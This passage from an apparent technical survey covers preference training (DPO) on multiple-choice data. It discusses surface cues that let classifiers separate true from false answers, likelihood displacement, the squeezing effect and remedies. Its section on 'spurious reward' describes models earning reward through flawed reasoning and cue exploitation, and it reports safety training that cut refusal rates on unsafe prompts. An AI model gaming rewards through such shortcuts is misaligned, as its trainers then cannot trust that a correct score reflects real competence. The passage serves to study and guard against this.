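In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, only the chosen answer is a short phrase in 60% of pairs, and only the rejected answer is in the other 40%. The difference for brevity is therefore 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The fact that table salt is a compound helps with one pair, so its difference is 0.001. The weight on brevity grows 200 times as fast as the weight on that fact.

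However, pretraining may also have given the model a general signal for whether a statement is true. If that signal favours the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in 20%, the difference is 0.6, and the signal grows three times as fast as the brevity cue. So the model doesn't always learn surface cues instead of facts, but it is most likely to when it has no reliable signal for truth on the subject.

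As the weight on a cue grows, pairs the cue ranks correctly count for less in training and pairs it ranks incorrectly count for more. The model then has to use other features to reduce the loss further, but this shift is slow at $\beta = 0.1$.

The experiments below measure how well surface cues separate true answers from false ones in existing datasets, and what classifiers learn from such data. They don't test this order in a DPO run.

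### Topic and association

Some wrong answers, such as "is playing the piano", are easy to rule out. A designer could avoid them by picking random wrong answers of the right type, such as replacing one city with another. Results in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this still leaves an easy cue.

The study tested whether a language model can use facts from English text when it works in Persian. It used 500 facts, such as where a person died, each with two sets of four false alternatives. The random alternatives came from other facts of the same kind, so the alternatives to a place of death were always other places. The hard alternatives were close to the truth, such as other major Iranian cities for an Iranian person. The model chose an answer by assigning probabilities to complete sentences.

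The main model was trained on English text and then on Persian text that never mentioned the people or things in the test. With five candidates, chance is 20%. In English, the model scored 67.4% against random alternatives and 51.6% against hard ones. In Persian, it scored 42.4% and 32.4%, respectively.

Oji and colleagues attribute the gap to association. A model that links Persian names with Iranian cities can often reject random alternatives without knowing the fact being tested. Part of the gap could also reflect real but incomplete knowledge, such as knowing only that a poet was Iranian.

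Separate results for Persian-related facts support the association account. Among facts that the model got right in English, it also got 55.2% of the Persian-related ones right in Persian with random alternatives, compared with 48.7% of the others. With hard alternatives the order reversed, to 25.0% and 41.5%. (The 25.0% rests on only about two dozen facts.)

These were test candidates, not rejected answers in training. But if a designer used the random alternatives as rejected answers in DPO, the model could reduce the loss by strengthening the link between Persian names and Iranian cities, which would not help it choose between Shiraz and Isfahan.

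### Length, negation and hedging

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) checked 14 datasets for cues in the wording of true and false answers. They used six features: whether the text opens with a negation, number of negations, amount of hedging, word count, average token length, and variety of vocabulary. They then used logistic regression to tell true answers from false ones by these features alone, without the question, and measured its accuracy by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

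The strongest cue was in HaluEval QA, a dataset of accurate and hallucinated answers. The hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, and the classifier scored 0.973. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA and has the same problem. On MedHallu, a medical dataset with model-written false answers, the six features scored 0.821 and word count alone scored 0.710, so matching answer lengths would still leave other cues.

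TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions that several studies in earlier sections used, has a weaker cue. The version that Namjoo and colleagues examined has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. The classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. Its accuracy fell to 62.5% without the negation count, but by only 0.9 points without the hedging feature.

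According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. If the two answers in a pair were independent, then in pairs where only one opens with a negation, that answer would be the true one 84% of the time.

This cue arises partly because the questions invite misconceptions, and the truthful reply to a misconception is often "no". Training on preference pairs made from TruthfulQA would still teach the model to contradict the question, which would be a problem when the question's premise is true.

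The direction of a cue can also differ between datasets. True answers in TruthfulQA tend to be slightly longer than false ones, whereas in HaluEval QA they are much shorter. A model that learned from HaluEval pairs to prefer short answers would have the wrong preference on TruthfulQA.

The project page reports a more direct test of what training on such data teaches. Language models wrote 131 new misconception questions with the cues reversed, so that the false answer has the negation, hedging or extra length and the true answer is a plain assertion. People then checked the questions. The researchers trained nine types of classifier on either the full TruthfulQA or a cleaned subset of 476 pairs and tested them on the reversed questions. Five types did significantly better after training on the cleaned subset. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

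| Classifier | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on 476 cleaned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 45.0 |
| BGE-large | 34.4 | 45.8 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 | 63.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 58.0 |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8 | 73.3 |

Llama-3.2-3B did far worse than guessing after training on the full set, as we would expect if it had learned the cue and the cue now pointed to the false answer. Two of the five models were still below 50% after cleaning. On a separate set of ordinary factual questions, cleaning made no clear difference. These models were classifiers, but DPO on the same pairs would reward negation in the same way.

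This also affects how to read the TruthfulQA scores in earlier sections. Chat training can make a model hedge and correct the user more often, which could raise its TruthfulQA score without making it better at telling true statements from false ones.

### Who wrote the answers

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) points out that the correct endings in HellaSwag may differ in style from the wrong ones, because people wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones. The paper tested four language models on the answer options from HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model did better than always picking the most common answer letter. The highest score was on HellaSwag, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 picked the correct ending 58.5% of the time.

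Training makes such cues much easier to exploit. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned classifiers, mainly Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on questions they had not trained on.

| Test | Who wrote the wrong answers | Chance | Accuracy without the question |
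|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | people | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | a language model | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | a language model | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | people | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | people and GPT-4-Turbo | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | people with help from language models | 10% | 34% |

According to Chandak and colleagues, Chizhov and colleagues found that a model could score up to 70% on HellaSwag without seeing the question. Chizhov's group then made GoldenSwag, a subset intended to have fewer flaws. Prompting a model without the question gives lower scores on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but a trained classifier scores higher. A designer who checks a dataset only by prompting can therefore miss cues that a model will learn in training.

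Given only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, without the questions, Qwen3-4B scored 23% when prompted and 41% after fine-tuning. MMLU-Pro expands MMLU's four options to ten, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote the added ones. A classifier that recognised all six additions would only have to choose among the original four, and the trained classifier scored 39% on MMLU's four options. The similar scores are consistent with the added options being easy to recognise, although other explanations are possible.

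A reader can see some of the remaining cues. In one biology question, the correct option is a long list of cell parts and the other options are short. In a chemistry question, the correct option is "0", and every other option ends in the unit J/K.

### What an options-only score can show

A model that scores well without seeing the question may be inferring the question from the options rather than relying on their style. Given only "sodium", "chlorine", "table salt" and "salt water", a reader could guess that the question is about elements, compounds and mixtures. Balepur and colleagues had Llama-2 write the missing question from ARC options and then answer it. Among 43 answerable invented questions that led to the correct option, 42% meant the same as the original. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from inference and knowledge.

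Other strategies work only when the options appear together. Suppose two options say in different words that Sydney is Australia's capital, and a third says that Canberra is. Only one option can be correct, so the two that mean the same must both be wrong. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner (TurnTrout), working with Mark Kurzeja, reported that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice TruthfulQA without using the question, by eliminating paraphrases and picking the odd one out.

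*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that the original test was for free-form answers, and that many of its reference answers paraphrased one another so that graders could recognise different wordings. The first multiple-choice version compared the probability of each answer separately. People later began to list all the options in the prompt, which made the odd-one-out rule possible. The two-option version from 2025 rules this out, but the 83% in the table above is for that version.

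For DPO in the text form, the cues that matter are those within a single answer, because the model computes each answer's probability without the others in the prompt. Balepur and colleagues tested such cues by having models judge each option alone, without the question. On ARC and MMLU, this worked less well than showing the options together, but on HellaSwag, two of the models, Mixtral and Phi-2, did better when they judged the endings separately. HellaSwag's endings therefore seem to contain cues that a model could learn from text-form training.

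### The likelihood-ratio gains reconsidered

Hamdan and Yuret's likelihood-ratio method produced the largest gains from wrong answers in this literature. They attribute the gains to knowledge the base model already had, and see this as support for the view that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and its format and style from later training. They add that later training also gives the model a preference for accuracy.

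Another possible explanation is that the wrong-answer adapter learned how wrong options are worded. The method subtracts that adapter's log-likelihood, so it would favour options that aren't worded like wrong ones. No published experiment on the method distinguishes between the two explanations, and how well each one fits differs between the method's two test sets.

The wording explanation is quite plausible for HellaSwag, where Mistral-7B's score rose from 83.2% to 96.3%. The wrong-answer adapter was trained on endings written by a language model, and the test's wrong endings came from the same process. Comparing a text's likelihood under two models is a standard way to decide which of two sources it came from. A classifier can reach 87% from the endings alone, and the base model's ability to pick the ending that fits the description could account for the rest of the score.

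ARC is harder to explain this way. Its training and test distractors also come from the same exams, so a cue could carry over from training to testing. But when Balepur and colleagues trained T5-Large, which is older and smaller than Mistral-7B, on the options alone, it scored 72.1% on HellaSwag and, on ARC, close to what it would get by always choosing the most common letter. If wording does give away the answers on ARC, the cue is too subtle for T5-Large to learn, though Mistral-7B might still learn it.

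Wrong options taken from other ARC questions produced a smaller gain than wrong options from the same question, which also counts against the wording explanation. Exam writers wrote both kinds, so a model should learn the general style of distractors equally well from either. That style can't account for the difference, but a cue that depends on the question still could, for example if distractors tend to repeat the question's words.

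The latent-knowledge explanation also has a weakness. If the knowledge is already in the model and training only brings it out, thousands of correct answers should do this as well as a few hundred wrong ones. On ARC, the correct answers were much less effective. Training on them left the strongest distractors nearly as probable as before, but the explanation doesn't account for why.

Hamdan and Yuret don't report how Mistral-7B scores on ARC when the prompt lists all the options. Their 60.0% for the base model comes from scoring each option separately, which can hide a lot of knowledge. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from the first section scored 25 points higher on HellaSwag by letter than by text. If Mistral-7B scored about 80% on ARC with the options listed, the method would mostly be recovering what another format already shows. Even a score that high wouldn't be conclusive, because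 listing the options also makes it possible to answer by elimination.

A better test would be to remove the question and have the two adapters score each ARC option after an empty prompt. If the difference between their scores still picked the correct option far more than 25% of the time, the cause would have to be the wording of the options or the model guessing the question. For now, wording probably explains a good part of the gain on HellaSwag and less of the gain on ARC.

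### Correct picks for the wrong reasons

In reinforcement learning, a model writes out its reasoning before it picks an option, so researchers can check whether the reasoning supports the pick. Guo and colleagues use the term "spurious reward" for a reward that the model earns with flawed reasoning. They model the chance that flawed reasoning still ends in the correct option as

$$(1-\lambda)\,s+\frac{\lambda}{n},$$

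where $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of pure guessing, and $s$ is the model's tendency to favour the correct option despite the flawed reasoning. Weak distractors make $s$ larger, because the model can eliminate them without understanding the question. With pure guessing, going from two options to ten lowers the chance from 50% to 10%.

Guo and colleagues then measured how often spurious rewards occurred. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate the reasoning and had people check its ratings. On MMLU-Pro, the rate of spurious rewards was 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten. On MedQA, it was 26.0% with the original distractors and 11.0% with the curated ones.

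They also found that the number of answer options in training affects how well a model later does on other questions. They trained models on the same MMLU-Pro questions with different numbers of distractors. The table gives accuracy in percent for the models trained with the fewest and the most distractors.

| Options in training | Llama-3.1-8B, 2-option test | Llama-3.1-8B, 10-option test | Qwen2-7B, 2-option test | Qwen2-7B, 10-option test |
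|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3 | 52.4 | 77.6 | 46.7 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 58.6 | 68.7 | 50.1 |

Each training set gave better results on the test with the matching number of options. For Qwen2, training with two options raised the score on the two-option test by 8.9 points and lowered the score on the ten-option test by 3.4 points. If the models had learned only facts and reasoning, the same training set should have done better on both tests. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models adapted to the number of options.

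Adding wrong options to the two-option training questions made up for much of their mismatch with the ten-option test. When the models wrote eight more wrong options for each question and were trained on the expanded set, Llama scored 56.1% on the test and Qwen2 scored 50.7%. Options written by stronger models worked no better on average, so the gain probably came from matching the test's format.

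For DPO, the mismatch is mainly a concern in the letter form, but a problem much like spurious reward arises in both forms. The loss falls whenever the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, whatever feature caused the change. Answers as short as "table salt" also contain no reasoning to inspect.

### Controls

The easiest check is an options-only baseline. A designer can train a second copy of the model on the same pairs with every question blanked out, then measure how often it prefers the correct answer on new pairs. If it does nearly as well as the model that had the questions, choosing the correct answer doesn't require much knowledge of the subject. The baseline has to be trained because GoldenSwag appeared free of surface cues when a model was only prompted. As Chandak and colleagues note, a single classifier gives only a lower bound on how separable the answers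 are, so a low score is some evidence against surface cues but doesn't rule them out. A high score also doesn't prove that a model with access to the question relies on those cues.

A regression on a few simple features can then show what the cue is. To remove it, Namjoo and colleagues give each pair a score,

$$b_i=\sum_f |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|,$$

where $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the standardized difference between the true and false answer on feature $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the regression's weight on that feature (not the constant in DPO). The sum includes only features on which the pair leans the same way as the dataset as a whole. Their procedure removes the pair with the highest score, fits the regression again, and repeats this until the AUROC is at most 0.53. It then puts back any pairs that don't push the AUROC above that limit.

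On TruthfulQA this kept 476 of the 790 pairs, with an AUROC of 0.528. Fourteen language models ranked in much the same order on the cleaned set as on the full one (rank correlation 0.915). In preference training, a designer may be able to discard fewer pairs, because a four-option question has three distractors and the designer can pick the one that brings the averages of the chosen and rejected answers closer together.

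Length is worth checking separately because it is easy to measure and was the main cue in HaluEval QA. The designer can drop pairs whose answers differ too much in length, as the LLM-jp developers did, or choose distractors so that the correct answer is the longer one about half the time. The second method is better for very short answers, where a one-word difference can produce a large length ratio.

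Having one author write both answers removes the difference between human and machine style, but it isn't enough by itself. Balepur and colleagues recommend using a consistent method for all the options. Chandak and colleagues tested a version of MMLU in which a language model had written the questions and all the options from source documents. Their classifier scored 61% without seeing the questions, compared with 39% on the original MMLU. A model may word a statement it copies from a document differently from a false one it makes up. For explanations, a designer could reduce this difference by asking the model to argue for each option in turn, with the same instructions every time.

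None of these steps can guarantee that the pairs are free of cues, so the test should also differ from the training data. If the training pairs use exam distractors, the test can use wrong answers from another exam, from a different model, or from people who never saw the training set. A set with reversed cues, like the 131 misconception questions, is an even stricter test. If the new distractors are about as hard as the original ones, a model that learned the facts should do about as well on the new test, while a model that learned the cue should do much worse.

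The most useful test is to ask about the same facts without options. The model writes an answer, and a second model compares it with the reference answer, a method that Chandak and colleagues call answer matching. They tried it on difficult math problems, where a rule-based program could check the answers. They measured agreement with that program by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when it compared answers with the reference. The far larger DeepSeek-V3 reached only 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference. Multiple-choice scoring of the same problems reached 0.26, mostly because the tested model picked the correct option on problems that it got wrong in free form.

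The main drawback of a free-form test is that it has to leave out questions that need their options. A filter for questions that make sense without their options kept about 5,500 of the 12,000 in MMLU-Pro. When people checked 800 of those, they judged only 493 to be specific enough and to have a single correct answer. The losses were heaviest in subjects such as law, psychology and history, so a free-form test on the remaining questions provides less information about those subjects.

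## When similar pairs lower the probability of the correct answer

Preference training can lower the loss while making the correct answer less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign when the lost probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. They note that almost any displacement is catastrophic in mathematics, where only a few answers are correct. The same is true of most exam questions, except when the probability moves to another wording of the correct answer.

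### How a pair can lower its own chosen answer

Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so after a small step the chosen answer's log-probability has changed in proportion to

$$g_w\cdot(g_w-g_l)=\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l.$$

The chosen answer becomes less likely if the overlap $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. The overlap is large when the parameter changes that make one answer more likely also make the other more likely.

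If every answer has its own logit, as in the one-symbol model, the chosen answer's probability can't fall, because the expression equals $1-\pi_w+\pi_l$, which is never negative. Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers.

A real model doesn't have separate logits. It converts the question into a vector $h$, the hidden state, and has another vector $W_z$, the unembedding, for each token $z$. The token's logit is the inner product of the two. Because all tokens share $h$, a change in $h$ moves all their logits at once. A DPO step on a pair of one-token answers moves $h$ in the direction $W_w-W_l$, which changes the logit of any token $z$ in proportion to

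$$\langle W_z,\; W_w-W_l\rangle.$$

A token outside the pair can therefore gain more than the chosen one, if its unembedding points further in that direction.

Suppose unembeddings have only two components. The first measures how much an answer has to do with salt, and the second measures how much it resembles a pure substance. "Table salt" is (2, 1), "salt water" is (2, 0), "oxygen" is (0, 2) and "is playing the piano" is (−2, −2), each treated as one token. The hidden state starts at (1, 1), which gives logits of 3, 2, 2 and −4. Oxygen is a wrong answer because it is an element, but it is not one of the exam's options.

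If "salt water" is the rejected answer, the direction is (0, 1), because the two answers have the same salt component and it cancels. For each unit that $h$ moves in this direction, the logit of "table salt" rises by 1, that of "oxygen" rises by 2 and that of "salt water" stays the same. The table gives the resulting probabilities. (The piano answer's probability is close to zero throughout.)

| Answer | Start | Rejecting "salt water", $h$ moved by 1 | Rejecting "salt water", $h$ moved by 2 | Rejecting "is playing the piano", $h$ moved by 0.4 |
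|---|---|---|---|---|
| table salt | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| salt water | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| oxygen | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

The last two columns have the same margin (0.2 at $\beta=0.1$) and the same loss. With the random negative, the direction is (4, 3), and table salt gains more than any other answer. With the near-miss, most of table salt's vector cancels, and $h$ has to move five times as far to reach the same margin.

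The example keeps the unembeddings fixed. If training updates them too, the chosen answer also gets the upward push from the one-symbol model. Razin and colleagues' formula for one-token answers amounts to the sum of the two effects:

$$\langle W_w-\bar W,\; W_w-W_l\rangle+(1-\pi_w+\pi_l)\,\|h\|^2,$$

where $\bar W$ is the average unembedding, weighted by probability. Only the first term can be negative. With the numbers in the example, the second term would be larger and table salt would gain. But if every unembedding were three times as long and $h$ a third as long, all the starting probabilities would be the same, the first term would be nine times larger and the second nine times smaller, and table salt would soon start to fall. The theory therefore allows displacement without making it inevitable.

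### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement happens in real models by training on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model has to agree or disagree with. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers for one pass, then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table shows the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten prompts.

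| Model | Chosen / rejected | Before | Lowest | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 | 0.27 | variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | variants of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 | 0.77 | variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 | 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |
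| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The falls range from 0.21 to 0.96. The largest was benign because the probability went to tokens such as lowercase "yes" or "Yes" with a leading space. In all the catastrophic cases, the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so subtracting one unembedding from the other cancels much of that shared meaning, and what is left can point towards "Yes". For every model and pair in the table, the part of $W_w-W_l$ perpendicular to $W_w$ was larger than the part along it.

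Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on training with many examples or long answers, or on the fine-tuning before DPO. These experiments show that displacement can happen with few examples and short answers, and Razin and colleagues got similar results without fine-tuning the model first.

Multiple-choice training is closest to this setup when the answers are single letters. The tokens "C" and "D" have similar roles, so their unembeddings may well be similar. The probability that "C" loses could go to a wrong answer such as "A", or harmlessly to "C" with a leading space.

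Other pairs in the file can lower the correct answer's probability further. According to the theory, when a pair's rejected answer is the correct answer to another question, training on that pair usually lowers the answer's probability for that question too, because the hidden states of different prompts nearly always have a positive inner product. This happens constantly in letter-form data, since "C" is correct for some questions and wrong for others. It also happens when a designer takes random negatives from the correct answers to other questions, although that practice has the advantage of stopping the model from learning that certain answers are usually correct.

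### A similarity score for longer answers

With longer answers, the hidden states after each token matter as well. Let $h_{w,k}$ be the hidden state after the model has read the question and the first $k-1$ tokens of the chosen answer, and let $S_w$ be the sum of these states over all the answer's tokens. $S_l$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

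$$\text{CHES}=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\|S_w\|^2.$$

A higher score means that the model represents the chosen and rejected answers more similarly, in which case the theory predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen answer. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

To test this, they ranked the pairs in two chat datasets by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a model on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the chosen responses' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores, in exactly the predicted order for all three models. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict the falls. So a shared word, as in "table salt" and "salt water",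 is not enough to tell whether a pair is risky.

CHES has two limitations for exam questions. First, almost all the inner products between hidden states are positive, so a long rejected answer tends to raise the score just by adding terms. A length-normalized version avoids this by replacing each sum with an average. Second, when answers are one token long, as in the letter form, both sums consist of the same hidden state, the one after the question, so CHES is zero for every pair and can't rank them.

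In safety training, DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the labels favoured refusals. This happened because most pairs contained two refusals.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) proposed another explanation, the squeezing effect. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, attributes this effect to "improperly applied gradient ascent", meaning the reversed SFT step that lowers the rejected answer's probability. In the one-symbol model, that step on its own raises every other answer's logit in proportion to that answer's probability, so the most likely of them gains the most, whether or not it is correct.

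Suppose a model gives "salt water" a probability of 0.60, "table salt" 0.30, "sodium" 0.10 and the piano answer almost 0. The table shows the effects of a downward push of size 1 alone and of a full DPO step, which also pushes up "table salt".

| Answer | Start | Only pushing down the piano answer | Only pushing down "salt water" | Full step, piano answer rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| salt water | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
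| table salt | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| sodium | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Pushing down the piano answer frees almost no probability, but it raises the probability of the wrong answer the model already rates most likely and lowers that of the correct answer. Pushing down "salt water" instead makes the correct answer more likely.

Razin and colleagues object that the chosen term undoes this effect, as the last column shows. The upward push on "table salt" lowers the logit of "salt water" by 0.60, as much as the downward push on the piano answer raises it. They prove that when the hidden state is fixed, training on one pair of one-token answers can never lower the chosen answer's probability, so squeezing alone can't explain displacement in that setting.

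Their experiments are also evidence against squeezing as the main cause. The chosen token started with an average probability between 0.65 and 0.99, so it was usually the most probable token, and squeezing should have raised its probability further.

The proof covers only one-token answers, though. In longer answers, the two pushes no longer cancel after the first token. When training pushes down "playing" after "is", it strengthens whatever word the model already preferred there. This affects "table salt" only through shared parameters, but long answers contain many such positions.

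*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* attributes squeezing to easy negatives. It argues that DPO's weighting is too weak for moderately easy ones, where $\sigma(m)$ is between about 0.8 and 0.99. Its remedy is the factor described earlier, which weakens the rejected term for unlikely answers. The paper tested this method on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On MMMU, a set of exam-style questions about images, the model scored 70.2% before training, 71.1% after DPO and 74.6% with the new method. On MMBench, which tests a range of visual skills, DPO left the score at 84.9% and the new method raised it to 89.6%.

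The method also changes the fine-tuning stage before DPO and mostly uses negatives sampled from the model. The paper attributes most of the gain to the weighting factor. If that is right, it is good evidence that easy negatives can hurt training, but benchmark scores don't show whether squeezing is the cause.

### What this means for near-misses and random negatives

The two explanations imply conflicting choices of rejected answers. If similarity is the main cause of displacement, near-misses are risky and random negatives are fairly safe. If squeezing is the main cause, random negatives are riskier, especially on questions where the model already gives a wrong answer more probability than the correct one. Near-misses are then better because they are often the wrong answers whose probability should fall. The evidence for similarity is stronger, since Razin and colleagues were able to predict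 from it which pairs would cause displacement.

But a wrong answer that a student might pick isn't necessarily similar to the correct one in the model's hidden states. A student might pick "salt water" as a compound, but a full explanation of why salt water is a compound could have quite different hidden states from an explanation of why table salt is one. Conversely, a copy of the correct explanation with one word changed would have nearly the same hidden states throughout, even if the change made it absurd.

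Edited copies like this are probably the most dangerous kind of pair. In the earlier chat experiment, swapping two tokens led to the collapse. After such a swap, training raises the probability of the same words in one context and lowers it in an almost identical one, so the two effects largely cancel, and the remaining effect may have little to do with quality. But edited copies don't always cause harm, and the corrupted grids in *DIARC* mostly produced small gains.

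Exam distractors are usually short phrases that differ in content from the correct answer, so they should be less likely than edited copies to lower its probability. However, none of the displacement experiments used exam distractors, and near-misses could have the benefits described earlier and still lower that probability. A designer can check for this by running DPO on a few hundred pairs and measuring the correct answer's probability before and after.

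### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to add the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss on the chosen answer, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. This increases the weight of the upward push on the chosen answer from $\beta\sigma(-m)$ to $\beta\sigma(-m)+\alpha$, and leaves the weight of the downward push on the rejected answer at $\beta\sigma(-m)$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, which Cho and colleagues describe as common settings, the weights at the start are 1.05 and 0.05. Training is then mostly SFT, and the choice of rejected answer matters much less. Cho and colleagues found that with $\alpha$ at 0.1 or below, the loss had much the same shape as in plain DPO, so a term that small may not solve the problem.

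In an experiment that trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, plain DPO lowered the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses. With the added term, the probability of the chosen responses approached 100%, and the model moved far from the reference model. The variant DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty only when the chosen answer's probability falls below its starting value. The model trained with DPOP stayed closer to the reference model in this run, but in a toy problem DPOP sometimes left the chosen answer's probability about where it started while responses outside the pair became more likely.

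**Bounding the rejected term.** In Bounded-DPO (BDPO), introduced earlier, the mixture that stands in for the rejected answer's probability is

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x).$$

Cho and colleagues recommend $\lambda=0.5$. The mixture then never falls below half the rejected answer's starting probability, so lowering the rejected answer can at most double the odds that enter the loss. They also prove that, for a single pair and a loss that falls at every step, the chosen answer keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its starting probability. This guarantee is fairly weak for exam questions, since it would still allow the probability of table salt to fall from 0.40 to 0.20.

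The drawback is that the model learns less from the rejected answer as that answer becomes less likely. The mixture multiplies the downward push by $\lambda\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{mix}}$, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.09 once the probability of "salt water" has fallen from 0.35 to 0.035. For a distractor, this drop in probability may be enough, because the model would then rarely give that answer.

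The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5 models.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with a fine-tuning term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO beat the next best method on all three by 0.7 to 0.9 points. But Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

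**Shrinking the rejected term.** In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor $f$ slightly below 1. They prove that one step of this method changes the chosen answer's log-probability, relative to one step of ordinary DPO, by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\,g_w\cdot g_l$. The overlap $g_w\cdot g_l$ is the same one as in the condition for displacement, so the method helps when it is positive. It was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs on a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model. Some pairs in that dataset are very similar. In one of the paper's examples, the chosen and rejected answers are both just "Female."

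However, the margin usually grows more slowly. If $f$ is too small, the model learns little from the rejected answers. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark scored out of 10, Llama-3-8B scored 6.51 after DPO, 6.12 with $f=0.5$ and 6.74 with $f=0.9$. Of the 16 settings that Yang and colleagues tried, including some that changed $f$ during training, seven did better than DPO on Llama and three did better on Qwen 2, so $f$ would need tuning for each model. They also tried $f=1.05$, which gives the rejected answer slightly more weight than usual, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

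A designer can also remove the most similar pairs without changing the loss. In their safety experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. Filtering raised the refusal rate more than adding a fine-tuning term did, although both prevented the drop. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

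Most exam datasets probably don't need filtering that discards 85% or more of the data, since their pairs don't consist of two acceptable answers. Such filtering might also remove the near-misses that teach the most. If a question has three distractors, a less wasteful option is to drop only the distractor with the highest score and keep the question, though Razin and colleagues didn't test this. They found that DPO caused no displacement on a set of human-labelled responses from many different models, which suggests that more varied answers can also help.

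### Why ranking the options can hide the damage

In the two-dimensional example, the odds of table salt against salt water rose from 2.7 to 20 when salt water was the rejected answer. A multiple-choice test with those two options would show a clear improvement. But without options, the model would output "table salt" 27% of the time, down from 58%, and "oxygen" 72% of the time.

The same thing can happen in real training. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the chosen answer often remained more likely than the rejected one even as its probability fell. Researchers who use DPO often report reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has gained on the rejected one since training began. This measure is even less informative, because both answers can become much less likely without changing it.

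Yang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B had almost the same reward accuracy with $f=0.95$ as with ordinary DPO, but the two models gave very different probabilities to the chosen responses in the test set. The perplexity of those responses, which is lower when a model gives the text a higher probability, was 4.5 with $f=0.95$ and 19.0 with DPO. These correspond to average probabilities per token of about 0.22 and 0.05.

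However, a low probability for the chosen response doesn't prove that a model gives bad answers. With $f=0.95$, Llama had much better perplexity than with DPO but a slightly lower MT-Bench score (6.44 versus 6.51). In chat there are many good responses, so the chosen one can become less likely without much harm. An exam question has fewer acceptable alternatives, but the model may still have switched from "table salt" to "Table salt" or to a full sentence.

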